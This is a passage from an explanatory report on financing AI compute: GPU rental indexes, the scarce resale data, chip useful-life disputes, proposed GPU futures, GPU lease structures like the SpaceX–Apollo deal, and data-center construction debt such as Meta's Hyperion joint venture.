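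For a loan, the one-year contract series is probably the most useful, because neoclouds rent out most of their capacity for six months or more. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, published in April 2026, explains that providers tend to hold their hourly prices steady and let the number of idle machines vary. Posted prices can therefore stay flat for months and then jump after the contract market has moved. SemiAnalysis has a commercial interest in the market because it sells this data and helps customers find GPUs, but it publishes falling prices as well as rising ones.

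### Hardly any recorded sales

There is far less evidence on sale prices than on rents. The broadest public record that Data Gravity found, from the tracker CCIR, has 3,009 listings over three years for 10,911 units, worth $26.3 million in total. That is about 0.3 percent of CoreWeave's $8.5 billion loan. By comparison, Manheim, whose auctions provide lenders' benchmark for used cars, handles more than 5 million transactions a year.

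The CCIR figures work out to about $2,400 per unit. New servers with H100s cost tens of thousands of dollars per GPU, so most of the recorded sales were probably of older or smaller chips. These sales give a lender almost no basis for estimating what 20,000 H100s would sell for. Owners also sell privately, and those sales are not recorded.

A more organized market has started to form. SiliconANGLE's *Compute Exchange opens secondary market for used Nvidia H100 and A100 GPUs* (2026) reported that Compute Exchange opened a marketplace in July 2026 for used H100s and for A100s, the previous generation. According to Data Gravity, the marketplace publishes reference quotes but does not hold the machines or settle the trades. The quotes are useful to sellers, but they do not prove that anyone would buy a large cluster at those prices.

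Chip makers have not established these values either. Even Nvidia's residual value guaranty for OpenAI's data centers excludes Nvidia's own equipment. The percentages for running clusters and removed servers are therefore opinions based on very few sales.

### Wear, failures and the people who run the cluster

Meta has published some of the best data on how often GPUs fail. While training its Llama 3 model, Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 H100s. Faulty GPUs caused 148 of them, and failures in the GPUs' memory caused another 72. McNulty derives a failure rate of about 9 percent a year from these figures, or roughly 50 failures a day in a cluster of 200,000 GPUs.

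Meta counted events that stopped its training run, and an operator can often fix such a fault with a restart or a warranty repair, so an owner does not have to throw away 9 percent of its chips every year. The data also covers less than two months at one cluster, so it cannot show whether failures become more common in the fourth or fifth year. Even if every failure destroyed a chip, about three-quarters of the chips would still work after three years, so physical wear alone would not justify assuming a useful life of only two or three years.

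Hardware failures affect the price of a running cluster. McNulty points out that a faulty GPU can produce wrong answers without crashing, so a buyer may not discover the fault until a model trained on the cluster turns out badly. The operator's staff learn which racks overheat and which cooling loops are unreliable, but much of that knowledge is never written down. If they leave when the operator fails, the new owner may get less work out of the same machines.

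Some lenders monitor the machines' performance in real time, so McNulty goes too far in describing their condition as invisible to lenders. But a lender that can see a cluster getting worse still needs someone to repair it. A buyer would reasonably pay more for a cluster that comes with test results, repair records and an operations team.

### The dispute over useful life

Michael Burry and Jim Chanos, investors known for betting against companies they consider overvalued, argue that AI chips have a much shorter useful life than big technology companies assume. Data Gravity puts their estimate at two to three years. According to 정, Burry claimed in 2025 that these companies were inflating their earnings by depreciating the chips too slowly. Depreciating a server over three years instead of six would double its yearly depreciation cost.

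Operators and chip sellers reply that customers keep renting older chips. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has called the company's computing hardware a durable, productive asset with high rental demand. What customers have paid is better evidence than Huang's description, because his company sells the chips.

#### What the rents show so far

The rental data show that an H100 still has economic use after three years, contrary to the claim that it has none. CoreWeave financed tens of thousands of H100s in August 2023, and the model still rented for about $2.74 an hour in October 2026. SemiAnalysis reported in April that some customers were renewing H100 contracts at the price they had agreed two to three years earlier, and that some renewals ran into 2028, when an H100 installed in 2023 would be about five years old. These reports are anecdotes from a firm that works with both sides,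 but they are consistent with the rise in its survey prices.

The rents do not yet prove that six years is right, because the oldest H100s are only about four years old and nobody has seen what they earn in years five and six. The A100 is a partial guide. Nvidia launched it in 2020, and SemiAnalysis still publishes an hourly rental index for it, so a six-year-old design can find customers. However, many of the A100s in use are younger than the design.

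Feeley argues that a loan can exceed the value of the chips securing it even if they don't become worthless. SemiAnalysis' composite index fell about 57 percent between the second half of 2023 and October 2025. If resale values fell as much, a $1 billion cluster would be worth about $430 million after two years, compared with a loan of $700 million before any repayment.

But GPU loans usually require some repayment during those two years. With the 54 level payments in the worked example, the operator would still owe about $423 million after two years, close to what Feeley thinks the cluster would be worth. The composite also starts near the peak of a shortage. If resale values had followed one-year contract prices instead, the cluster would be worth about $570 million. Feeley's figures show a real danger for loans with large final payments, but a smaller one for loans that amortize quickly.

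In late October 2026, Feeley wrote that a sustained recovery in H100 rents would change this view, but that there was no sign of one. One-year contract prices had already risen by about 40 percent between October 2025 and the following spring. Whether that increase counts as sustained depends on how long the present shortage lasts.

#### Old chips against more efficient ones

A new chip can make an old one unprofitable by doing the same work with less electricity. Nvidia's specifications for 16-bit arithmetic, which developers often use to train models, give these peak speeds:

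| Chip | Trillion operations per second | Power | Operations per watt, compared with the A100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A100 | 312 | 400 watts | 1.0 |
| H100 | about 990 | 700 watts | 1.8 |
| B200 | about 2,250 | 1,000 watts | 2.9 |

The B200 therefore does about 1.6 times as much work per watt as the H100. Real programs rarely reach peak speed, and the gain varies with the kind of work.

At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, an H100 uses about 7 cents of electricity an hour. Even if cooling and the rest of the server doubled or tripled that, the cost would be small next to a rent of $2.74 an hour. An owner with spare power would earn more by renting the chip out than by switching it off.

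The calculation changes where power is scarce. In early September, Ornn's hourly prices were $3.28 for an H100 and $6.75 for a B200. Per kilowatt of chip power, the H100 earned about $4.70 an hour and the B200 $6.75. An owner who couldn't get more power, but could get B200s at a reasonable price, might replace H100s that were still profitable. The owner could sell the H100s to someone with cheap power, but the lender's collateral would then be worth only what the removed servers could sell for.

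Customers were also paying about 10 percent more per unit of peak computing on an H100 than on a B200. That is unusual for an older product and suggests that many customers would have preferred newer chips but could not get them. 정 attributes the rise in H100 rents to this shortage of newer chips.

#### Whether inference will keep old chips busy

Operators often say that old chips will move from training models to inference, which means running finished models for users. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference*, from September 2026, supports this view with figures on open models, which anyone can download and run. The cheapest suitable open model completed a task for about a fifth of what a comparable closed model cost. Companies that ran open models on rented GPUs could produce a million output tokens (pieces of text) for $0.12 to $0.35. Ornn argues that demand for open-model inference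 keeps older GPUs useful after new ones arrive. Its cost estimates assume that the rented chips are busy all the time, which few customers manage. Ornn also earns money from GPU price data.

In April, SemiAnalysis reported a different division of work between older and newer GPUs. Large models that send each request through only part of their network ran best for users on Nvidia's newest systems, which connect 72 GPUs, while H100s could still offer the best value for training. Demand for H100s was strong, but not all of it came from inference. Lenders should be wary of forecasts that assume an old cluster will move from training to inference, because its usefulness for inference will depend on which models customers run in 2028 or 2029.

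### When the first contracts end

Data Gravity estimates that contracts from 2023 and 2024 will begin to expire in large numbers in 2027. If a loan outlasts its contract, the lenders then face re-leasing risk, the chance that the next customer pays less or that there is no next customer. For the worked loan, the gap to cover after month 36 is $1.35 per rented hour plus operating costs, assuming the GPUs are rented 80 percent of the time.

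The market strongly favored owners when contracts came up for renewal in early 2026. When SemiAnalysis looked for as few as 64 H100s or H200s, half the providers it asked were completely sold out. Demand had jumped as people began using AI agents, while rising memory prices made new servers more expensive and delayed some projects. Customers had already booked all the new capacity due before August or September.

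Large AI developers also kept supply off the market by renewing contracts for their existing H100 clusters. This helps lenders while it lasts, but if two or three of these developers moved to newer chips in the same year, tens of thousands of H100s could become available at once. SemiAnalysis lists the growth of newer clusters, the chip shortage and AI developers' revenue as the three things that will decide where rents go.

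The price indexes may also overstate what a lender could earn from a whole cluster, since a rent of $2.40 for a small order may not hold for thousands of GPUs. AI developers sign most of the four- and five-year deals, usually for new clusters whose design they can influence. One-year contracts serve smaller customers and the overflow from large ones. An operator re-leasing 20,000 older GPUs might therefore have to divide them among many customers, leave some idle while it looks for those customers, and accept shorter terms.

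### What GPU futures could hedge

A futures contract fixes a price today for something in a later month. An operator that fears lower rents could sell GPU futures and receive money if rents fell. CME Group, an American exchange company, planned to launch two such contracts on October 5, 2026, one for the H100 and one for the B200.

CME Group's *Initial Listing of Two (2) Compute Futures Contracts* (2026) sets the size of each contract at 730 GPU-hours, which is one GPU for a month. The contracts settle in cash against Silicon Data's indexes, so sellers don't deliver any computing time. CME Group would list contracts for 36 consecutive months.

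#### The launch did not happen on time

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures markets, was still reviewing the idea when the date came. *Wall Street's GPU Futures Push Stalls at the CFTC* (Campbell) reported in September that CME Group would not get approval in time. On October 23, CME's chief executive, Terry Duffy, was still hoping for approval "sooner rather than later" (Basar, 2026, *CME on Track for Record Year*). Other exchanges, including Nodal and Architect, were also seeking approval as of November 18 (Srinivasan, 2026, *Compute Desk raises $45m to build clearing infrastructure for compute futures*).

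The CFTC is concerned about the quality of the price data. Its *Request for Comment on the Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts* (2026) notes that buyers and sellers mostly set prices in private deals, and that a few large companies may be able to influence those prices. The agency's preliminary view is that computing may not yet be uniform enough, or trade often enough, to support futures. Srinivasan (2026) reports in *CFTC weighs approach to compute derivatives as AI economy expands* that the agency had received more than 100 responses by late October.

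Duffy objects to the long review because Kalshi, a prediction market, already offers a similar product (Bautzer, 2026, *CFTC accused of ‘double standards’ on compute futures*). But the disagreement among the H100 indexes gives the CFTC some reason for caution. CME Group, Architect and Intercontinental Exchange are also building their contracts on different benchmarks (Chmiel, 2026, *CFTC Plans AI Compute Derivatives Consultation as CME Targets October 5*). Two traders who hedge H100 rents for the same month could therefore receive different amounts.

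#### A hedge for the worked loan

Suppose the futures were trading and the operator with 20,000 GPUs sold 20,000 contracts for one month at $2.50. If the index settled at $1.80, each contract would pay $511, or $10.2 million in all. That would make up for the lower rent, provided customers rented the GPUs at about the index price.

If the GPUs stood empty, the operator would still receive $10.2 million but would lose all $36.5 million of its expected rent. Futures protect against a lower market price, but not against a customer defaulting, a cluster breaking down or an operator failing to replace a departing customer.

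Futures also wouldn't cover the months when the loan in the example depends on new customers. Those are months 37 to 54, and on the day of signing, futures would cover only the first 36. The operator could hedge each later month once CME Group listed it, but would wait a year and a half to hedge the last one. If rents fell during the wait, the hedge would lock in the lower price.

A hedge can cause a cash shortage, because exchanges collect losses on futures daily while the operator earns its rent monthly. If the operator had hedged all 18 months and every futures price rose by 59 cents, as Ornn's H100 price did between August and September, it would owe about $155 million almost at once. That is more than three times the example's $47 million reserve. The operator might earn the money back later through higher rents, but the lenders would have to allow for the payments when they wrote the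 loan.

#### The difference between an index and a rack

The operator's rent may not follow the index. According to CME Group's *The new currency for the AI economy*, the futures would track the hourly on-demand prices of neoclouds but not hyperscalers. Most neocloud income, however, comes from longer contracts. Between October 2025 and March 2026, SemiAnalysis' one-year contract price rose 38 percent while its composite index barely moved. The futures would use a different index, but the gap shows how much two measures of H100 rent can diverge within six months.

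Unused GPU-hours also cannot be stored, so, as 杨 explains, the usual method of pricing commodity futures does not apply to them. Traders can buy oil now and store it for delivery next year, which ties today's price to later ones. The price of GPU-hours for a month three years away would rest mainly on traders' guesses about supply and demand, and few traders may be willing to guess.

Futures on rent also leave a lender exposed to everything else that affects a sale. Two clusters of H100s can have the same market rent but different resale prices because one is in poor condition, sits in an expensive building or would cost more to move. A lender could use futures to make its rent forecast more dependable, but it would still have to find a buyer for the machines.

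## Leasing GPUs from a separate owner

A company that needs GPUs can rent them from an SPV instead of borrowing to buy them. The lease determines who loses money if the used chips sell for less than expected. In some leases, the SPV's investors take that loss. In others, the company pays the full cost of the chips through its rent and owns them at the end, so the lease works much like a loan.

### How a chip lease works

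1. Investors put equity into a new SPV, and lenders buy its debt.
2. The SPV uses the money to buy servers from the manufacturer.
3. The servers go to a data center that the user has chosen, and the user runs them.
4. The user pays rent, usually every month or quarter, and the SPV uses it to pay its lenders.
5. When the lease ends, the user returns the servers, renews the lease or buys them.

In a "triple net" lease, the user also pays for insurance, taxes and maintenance, so the SPV does little except collect rent. A "hell-or-high-water" clause requires the user to pay even if the machines break down or stand idle. This protects lenders better than a neocloud's take-or-pay contract, because a neocloud's customer can usually withhold payment for poor service.

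The rent depends on the residual value, which is what the SPV expects the servers to be worth at the end:

> rent = (cost − residual value / (1 + r)^n) × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

Suppose an SPV leases out a $1 billion cluster for 60 months and wants a return of 9 percent a year. If it expects the servers to be worthless at the end, it must charge about $20.8 million a month. If it expects to sell them for $200 million, it can charge $18.1 million, which saves the user about $159 million over five years. But if the servers then sell for only $50 million, the SPV is $150 million short. Its equity investors lose money first, and its lenders lose only if they were relying on the sale for repayment. The user bears the loss only if it has promised to buy the servers or guaranteed their price.

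### Valor's $5.4 billion purchase for xAI

Valor Compute Infrastructure (VCI) is a fund that buys GPUs and leases them to AI companies. Apollo's *GPU Lease Financing to Support xAI's Second Data Center* (2026) announced in January that VCI was buying $5.4 billion of equipment, including Nvidia GB200 GPUs, to lease to an xAI subsidiary. Apollo, an investment firm that manages about $908 billion, led $3.5 billion of the financing.

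Apollo's *VCI Asset Holdings 2*, a transaction summary on State Street's website, gives the main terms. A new SPV buys the GPUs directly from the manufacturer and leases them out for five years on a triple net basis. Investors led by Valor Equity Partners supply $1.9 billion of equity, or 35 percent of the price. The lenders hold five-year senior notes with the first claim on the SPV's assets. The notes pay a fixed 7.375 percent and mature in February 2031. Their investment-grade rating is private, meaning the rating agency does not publish it.

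SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company, bought xAI in February 2026 and now guarantees the lease. According to the summary, this guarantee supports the rating.

VCI's investors keep the chips when the lease ends, and Valor advertises "upside through ownership of the compute assets". Each 10 percent of their original price that the chips retain at that point is worth $540 million to the SPV, equal to 28 percent of the equity. Its investors are therefore exposed to the resale price of used chips, for which there is almost no sales record. Nvidia is one of these investors, so it shares some of the risk that the chips it sold will lose value.

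Valor's founder, Antonio Gracias, also sits on SpaceX's board, according to World Auto Forum's *SpaceX reveals Musk company links, from Cybertrucks and jets to stock investments*. SpaceX disclosed payments of $885 million under its Valor leases in 2025 and $857 million in the first two months of 2026. Because the two companies are closely connected, the rent may not reflect what an unrelated user would pay.

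### SpaceX's $51.3 billion lease

SpaceX signed a far larger lease on December 1, 2026, and disclosed it three days later. The lessor, which is managed by an Apollo affiliate, will buy the equipment in batches and lease each batch to SpaceX separately. *SpaceX signs to rent up to $51.3 billion of GPUs* (Second Order by TKN, 2026), a newsletter article, reports the terms from SpaceX's filing, and Cape Fear Advisors reports the same upfront payment, repayment schedule and interest rate. The October terms below come from *SpaceX commits to ~$40B GPU finance lease with Apollo-managed entity* (secwatch.observer, 2026), a machine-written summary of an earlier filing.

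| Term | October commitment letter | December lease |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cost of the equipment | — | Up to about $51.3 billion |
| Principal that SpaceX repays through rent | About $40 billion | About $43.6 billion |
| Payment before each purchase | None | 15%, or about $7.7 billion in total |
| Principal due each quarter | One-twentieth | One-nineteenth |
| Interest rate | Not yet set | About 8.28% on average, fixed |
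| Length of each lease | 5 to 5¼ years | About 5 years |

If the lessor buys everything, SpaceX will repay about $2.3 billion of principal a quarter. Interest adds about $0.9 billion to the first full payment and falls as SpaceX repays the debt. Total interest comes to roughly $9 billion. SpaceX pays separately for power, buildings and staff.

SpaceX can buy the chips for a nominal sum once it has paid all the rent. It can end the lease early only by paying off the balance and a make-whole amount. SpaceX bears the residual-value risk because it pays the whole cost whatever the chips are worth.

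On the same $1,000 million cluster, SpaceX's terms would leave about $313 million outstanding after three years, compared with $265 million in the earlier loan example. A distressed sale of removed servers at 30 percent of the purchase price would not quite repay the $313 million. The chips protect the lenders less than in the earlier example, but the lenders can also claim the rent from SpaceX.

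#### Where the money comes from

The lessor raised its money from outside investors before SpaceX signed. Reuters' *Apollo, Goldman lead $44 billion SpaceX GPU debt financing* (2026) reported on November 20 that Apollo and Goldman Sachs had priced about $44 billion of senior and subordinated notes. BlackRock, Goldman Sachs Asset Management and accounts advised by KKR made the anchor commitments. The money will buy Nvidia's next-generation Vera Rubin chips for delivery in the first half of 2027.

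The notes roughly equal the $43.6 billion that SpaceX will repay, and SpaceX's upfront payment covers the rest of the equipment cost. In VCI's case, outside investors put in 35 percent of the cost and take the first losses. Here SpaceX, the user of the equipment, puts in 15 percent, and the subordinated noteholders take losses before the senior lenders.

*华尔街官宣迄今最大GPU租赁融资，就算是SpaceX也得支付“AI溢价”* (2026), an article from the Chinese financial news service 财联社, identifies the buyer of the GPUs as Saturn Funding Trust. It cites the rating agency KBRA, which says the trust is bankruptcy remote and the lease has a hell-or-high-water clause. KBRA also says the quarterly rent is meant to repay all of the debt, so the lenders would need a second user or a buyer for the chips only if SpaceX defaults.

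### Why lenders rely on SpaceX's own credit

According to *SpaceX, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), an investment-grade rating on chip debt can be based on the borrower, the customer contracts or the supplier. Nvidia, the supplier, already owns shares in SpaceX, but it is unclear from the filings whether this lease is part of Nvidia's new financing platform. SpaceX has large customers for its computing, but they can leave too early for their payments to support five years of rent.

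Anthropic has agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 for capacity at SpaceX's Colossus data centers. Either side can end the agreements on 90 days' notice, according to SpaceX's prospectus, as quoted by Willison (2026). Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX Inks $30 Billion Computing Power Deal With Google* (2026) reports that Google will pay $920 million a month from October 2026 through June 2029. Google can reportedly also leave on 90 days' notice, but only after December 31, 2026.

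At full rates, the two customers pay SpaceX about $6.5 billion a quarter, roughly twice the highest quarterly rent on the new lease. If both gave notice, SpaceX could count on only about another $6.5 billion from them, while it might still owe tens of billions in rent. Even if neither cancels, both contracts end about three years before the last chip leases expire.

Google could save money by leaving its GPU lease if equivalent capacity became available at a lower price. The contract covers about 110,000 GPUs, according to Particle.news' *SpaceX Files $920 Million‑a‑Month Google GPU Lease Ahead of IPO*, so Google pays about $11.46 per GPU-hour. That is well above the $6.75 that Ornn reported for a B200 in September, although Google's fee also covers other processors and memory, and a large, connected cluster is worth more than scattered chips.

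SpaceX has other income to pay the rent. Second Order by TKN reports that the company's total revenue was $14.58 billion in the third quarter of 2026. The segment that sells computing and AI products brought in about 52 percent of that, and its revenue rose from $813 million to $7.56 billion in a year. At the full rate, Anthropic's payments would make up about half of that segment's revenue.

SpaceX's credit therefore depends partly on the cancellable contracts. Rallies' *SpaceX Secures Baa1, BBB+ and BBB Ratings* reports that the agencies cited $75 billion of AI computing deals when they gave SpaceX its first investment-grade ratings. The Anthropic and Google contracts total almost exactly $75 billion if both run to the end, so the agencies were probably counting them. The agencies also cited SpaceX's 12 million Starlink satellite internet customers and noted its heavy spending and governance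 risks.

Bond investors wanted more interest than those ratings would usually require. 财联社 reports that the largest class of notes, about $25.2 billion, yielded 8.259 percent, compared with an average of 5.95 percent on American investment-grade bonds that day. Besides the general risk of AI, it mentions two reasons: SpaceX's earlier unsecured bonds had fallen sharply in price after their sale, and many bond buyers were unfamiliar with GPU financing. In June, the Business Times' *‘A lot of leeway’* (2026) had described SpaceX as burning cash and relying on future growth.

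SpaceX's rate is also more than a percentage point above the 7 percent effective rate on CoreWeave's DDTL 4.0. SpaceX must pay unconditionally, while Meta can withhold money if CoreWeave's service fails. Lenders still charged less on the loan backed by Meta's payments, which suggests that they care more about the payer's financial strength than about how strict the payment terms are, although interest rates also rose between the two deals.

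### When a lease counts as debt

American accounting rules require a company to record almost every lease longer than a year as an asset and a liability. A finance lease resembles a purchase, and analysts usually count the liability as debt. Companies list the liability for an operating lease separately and usually leave it out of their debt. A lease is a finance lease if any of these is true:

- The user gets ownership at the end.
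- The user has an option to buy that it is reasonably certain to use.
- The lease covers most of the asset's remaining economic life. Companies commonly set the line at 75 percent.
- The rent, discounted to today, covers substantially all of the asset's value. The usual line is 90 percent.
- The asset is so specialized that the owner will have no other use for it.

GPUs have such short lives that a five-year lease almost always meets at least one test on this list. It covers 83 percent of a six-year life and all of a four-year life. In the example with a $200 million residual value, the present value of the rent is about 87 percent of the cost, which is below the usual threshold, but the lease is still too long to qualify as an operating lease. A company that wants an operating lease for new chips has to rent them for a shorter time and find an owner willing to take a real risk on their resale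 value.

财联社 says the SpaceX structure is meant to keep the trust's borrowing off SpaceX's balance sheet and help SpaceX stay investment grade. The trust's notes may stay off the balance sheet, but SpaceX would almost certainly use its option to buy the chips for a nominal sum, so it would have to record a rent liability of nearly the same size. secwatch.observer calls the deal a finance lease in its October summary, while Second Order by TKN notes that the December filing leaves the accounting open. SpaceX would normally record the lease for each batch of chips only when it can start using them, so most of the liability should appear in 2027.

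Fitch considered the lease before the liability appeared. Moadel (2026), in *SpaceX Falls 3% Despite Fitch Holding Rating After $40B GPU Lease*, reported in October that the agency had kept SpaceX's rating after the lease was announced. The lease gives SpaceX more time to pay for the chips, but little evidence suggests that it hides the debt from anyone assessing the company's credit.

Some of the Valor leases are already on SpaceX's balance sheet. World Auto Forum reports that SpaceX treated them as "failed sale-leasebacks". In a sale-leaseback, a company sells equipment and rents it back. If the company keeps control of the equipment, for example because the leaseback is a finance lease, accountants treat the sale as failed and the sale price as a loan. gmt8press' *SpaceX's debt grew by nearly two-thirds last year* (2026) puts the liability at $4.5 billion. That is about half of the rise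 in SpaceX's debt during 2025, from $14 billion to $23 billion, which *SpaceX Debt Jumped to $23 Billion Last Year* (Pau and Weinberg, 2026) reported from the company's prospectus.

### Leases compared with loans

| | GPU-backed loan | Lease in which the investors keep the chips | Lease with a nominal purchase price |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Legal owner during the term | The operator's SPV | The lessor | The lessor |
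| Who gains or loses on resale | The operator | The lessor | The user |
| Who deducts the chips' cost from US taxable income | Usually the operator | Usually the lessor | Usually the user |
| Accounting | The operator records the chips and the loan | The user records a liability, which may not count as debt | The user records a liability that counts as debt |
| If the operator or user goes bankrupt | The lenders have a claim on the collateral | The user must keep the lease and pay, or return the chips | A court would probably treat the lessor as a secured lender |

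A lessor mainly needs the rent and can leave the user to run its own business, while lenders to a neocloud oversee its accounts and customer contracts. SpaceX, for example, chooses the data centers for its leased chips and can use the chips for its own AI models or rent them to others.

A company with little taxable profit can have a tax reason to lease. Since 2025, US law has let the tax owner of most new equipment deduct its full cost in the first year. A profitable lessor can use that deduction immediately and pass on part of the benefit through lower rent. But SpaceX's lease has a nominal purchase price, so the tax authorities would probably treat SpaceX as the owner from the start, and this tax benefit is unlikely to explain the lease.

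The treatment of a lease in bankruptcy also depends on its substance rather than its name. If a user with a true lease goes bankrupt and wants to keep the chips, it must make up the missed rent and continue paying. If a court decides that the lease is a secured loan, it can limit the lessor's secured claim to what the chips are worth. A lessor owed $500 million on chips worth $300 million would then be an unsecured creditor for the other $200 million. Under American commercial law, a lease usually counts as a secured loan if the user cannot cancel it and can buy the chips for a nominal price. The lessor should therefore file a public notice of its claim, as other GPU lenders do.

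### Whether chips can be leased like aircraft

Airlines have long rented aircraft from investors who expect to lease them again or sell them. VCI's equity investors are making a similar bet on chips. SpaceX's lenders depend on the chips' re-lease or resale value only if SpaceX defaults.

Aircraft last much longer than GPUs. KBRA (2026) describes a $1.08 billion portfolio of 28 aircraft with an average age of 6.4 years and 6.6 years left on their leases. CoreWeave would have fully depreciated a GPU of that age, and no H100 is that old yet. In a June report on renting chips to a second customer, KBRA (2026) distinguishes a chip's useful life from its economic life. A chip may still work after its first lease, but the lessor needs someone willing to pay an attractive price for it. That depends partly on how much computing the chip does for the power it uses and whether it suits the work customers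 then want to run.

Aircraft lenders also have decades of evidence. PK AirFinance, an Apollo affiliate dating from 1983, had made more than $40 billion of loans in 3,000 transactions by the end of 2024, according to KBRA. SpaceX's lease would finance a similar amount for one user, with a type of chip that has no resale history. The aircraft in the $1.08 billion portfolio, by contrast, are leased to 16 companies in 14 jurisdictions, so one company's failure would not stop all the rent.

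That spread mattered when Spirit Airlines stopped flying on May 2, 2026. KBRA (2026) found that Spirit's aircraft made up 2.4 to 11.5 percent of the value of each of five financings, which generally still had 1.4 to 1.8 times the cash they needed for debt payments. Aircraft leases can still lose money, because a bankrupt airline may reject some leases and renegotiate others at lower rent. For two financings, KBRA had assumed from the start that at least 60 percent of lessees would default over a four-year downturn.

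Repossession is easier for aircraft too. American bankruptcy law generally lets a lessor take back an aircraft after 60 days unless the airline makes up its missed payments and keeps to the lease. Many countries have also joined a treaty that created an international register of claims on aircraft. Chip lessors have no equivalent protections, and they cannot move a cluster to its next user as easily.

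Morales (2026), in *Lenders back SpaceX's $43 billion Nvidia GPU deal*, reports that SpaceX's lenders also worry that the chips could end up in orbit, where nobody could repossess them, and that the lease may not require in writing that they stay on Earth. Apollo and Goldman Sachs say the chips are for SpaceX's computing on the ground. But according to Apollo's summary of the VCI deal, Musk believes space could be the cheapest place for computing in as little as three years, well before the new leases end.

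## Financing the building and its power supply

A data center building can outlast several generations of the chips inside it. Tenants often sign leases of 15 years or more, so the landlord can repay a loan over a similar period. If a landlord with a 15-year lease had to repay within five years, as GPU borrowers usually do, only a third of the rent would be available to cover the debt. Landlords therefore usually borrow through a separate SPV that owns the land, the building, and its power and cooling equipment. The tenant finances its own chips, and the landlord's lenders do not depend directly on the resale value of GPUs.

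New chips can still make a building outdated. White & Case's *Debt markets evolve as data center boom builds* points out that older data centers may need new power and cooling systems, and that tenants may move to cheaper, more modern sites when their leases end.

### From construction loan to permanent debt

In September 2025, the credit firm Eagle Point planned to lend about $150 million against land in Hubbard, Texas, where Nexus Data Centers wanted to build. Anthropic then became the main tenant, and Google agreed to guarantee the senior debt. By August 2026 the financing had grown to about $16 billion, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic德州数据中心获13亿私募贷，规模一年翻近9倍* (2026), a Chinese article that relays Bloomberg's reporting. Morgan Stanley and other banks were arranging about $15 billion of it. Eagle Point was providing the other $1.3 billion as mezzanine debt, which ranks behind the banks' loans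 and carries a higher interest rate.

Construction loans usually last three to five years, according to *Hyperscaler Data Centers* (Messina, Moniri and colleagues, 2025). Before lending, banks expect to see the signed lease, a building contract with a guaranteed maximum price, an appraisal, and technical and environmental reports. They generally lend 60 to 80 percent of the cost, according to Foley & Lardner. White & Case reports that private credit funds typically charge 1.5 to 2 percentage points more than banks.

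A developer can also increase its loan as a campus grows. The Real Deal's *DataBank lands more than $1B boost for Red Oak data center megacampus* (2026) reports that the developer DataBank borrowed $2 billion in April for the first three of eight planned buildings near Dallas and added $650 million in June.

Once the tenant is paying rent, there is no longer a risk that the building will go unfinished, so new lenders will provide longer and usually cheaper debt. The owner uses it to repay the construction loan, which bankers call a take-out. ArentFox Schiff's *An Introduction to US Data Center Financing Structures for AI Infrastructure Development* compares the main forms of take-out.

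| Form | How investors get their money back | Where it works best |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Private placement | From notes that the owner sells directly to insurers and other institutions | A large campus with a strong tenant |
| Asset-backed securities (ABS) | From the leases on a pool of data centers, to which the owner can add buildings | An operator with many finished sites |
| Commercial mortgage-backed securities (CMBS) | From a mortgage on one building or a fixed group | Property with steady rent that the owner does not expect to swap |

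The building on the 200 MW campus described earlier costs $2.2 billion. A 70 percent construction loan would be $1.54 billion, and the owners would put in the other $660 million. Suppose the finished building earns $190 million a year after the landlord's costs, and the lenders who refinance it charge 6 percent and require income of 1.14 times the loan payments. Over a 15-year lease, that income can fully repay a loan of about $1.62 billion, which is $80 million more than the owners need to pay off the construction loan.

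The owners could take out more money by leaving a balloon payment due at the end of the lease. If buyers would pay $2.9 billion for the building, a $2 billion loan would be just under 70 percent of its value, the top of the usual range for ABS according to ArentFox Schiff. The owners would get back $460 million, most of their original investment. But with the same yearly payments, the balloon would be about $910 million, and repaying it would depend on the tenant renewing or someone else moving in. Clifford Chance's *The Data Center Lease is the Bond* (2026) says rating agencies give little or no credit for renewals that the tenant is free to refuse.

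Nexus has not reached this stage. It may sell high-yield bonds to replace the bank debt, but it needs a credit rating first. Debt can be hard to sell even when the tenant is strong. The Information's *Meta Data Center Deal Tests Limits of AI Debt Markets* reports that the developer CleanSpark had to offer investors big concessions to finance a data center for Meta.

### Meta's Hyperion joint venture

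Some developers avoid the later refinancing by selling long-term bonds before the building is finished. Investors in Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana bought bonds that cover both construction and 20 years of rent.

On October 21, 2025, Meta announced a joint venture with funds managed by Blue Owl (Meta, 2025). The funds own 80 percent and Meta owns 20 percent. Meta contributed land and unfinished buildings, the Blue Owl funds contributed about $7 billion in cash, and the venture paid Meta about $3 billion. The owners share development costs of about $27 billion in proportion to their stakes. These costs cover the buildings, power, cooling and network connections, but not the servers.

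The borrower is a holding company called Beignet Investor. Slashdot's *Meta Auditor EY Raised Red Flag on Data-Center Accounting*, which relays the Wall Street Journal, says that Beignet holds only Blue Owl's share of the joint venture, though some accounts describe it as the joint venture itself. Beignet sold $27.3 billion of bonds, although Blue Owl's 80 percent share of the development cost is only $21.6 billion. Much of the difference probably goes to interest, which at 6.58 percent on the full debt is about $1.8 billion a year, or $6.5 billion before rent starts in June 2029.

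#### What Meta has to pay

Meta's initial leases last four years, and it can extend them four times, for a total of 20 years. In its quarterly report for March 2026, Meta puts the initial rent commitment at about $12.31 billion, which is less than half of Beignet's debt. Bondholders therefore need Meta to either renew the leases or pay to leave.

That payment comes from Meta's residual value guarantee. Each property has a threshold, and the thresholds total about $28 billion at first and decline over time. If Meta leaves a property and certain other conditions are met, it pays up to the amount by which the property's market value falls below the threshold. For example, if a property had a threshold of $6 billion and a market value of $4 billion, Meta would pay up to $2 billion. The guarantee covers the first 16 years of operations, which should include every date on which Meta could decline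 to renew.

Meta also takes most of the construction risk. According to *Study*, an investor's summary of the terms by findvalue23, Meta must pay full rent from June 1, 2029, even if the campus is late. It receives credits that the venture pays back gradually. Meta covers any costs above 105 percent of the budget.

S&P rated the bonds A+, one step below Meta's own rating. ArentFox Schiff reports that they were priced at about 225 basis points over Treasuries and that scheduled payments will repay them in full by 2049. The guarantee made the high rating possible, because a four-year lease alone could not support debt lasting that long. Bloomberg's *Meta’s Backstop Is Linchpin for $26 Billion AI Data-Center Deal* (2025) reported that the guarantee led to a bidding war among lenders.

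#### Why the debt is not on Meta's balance sheet

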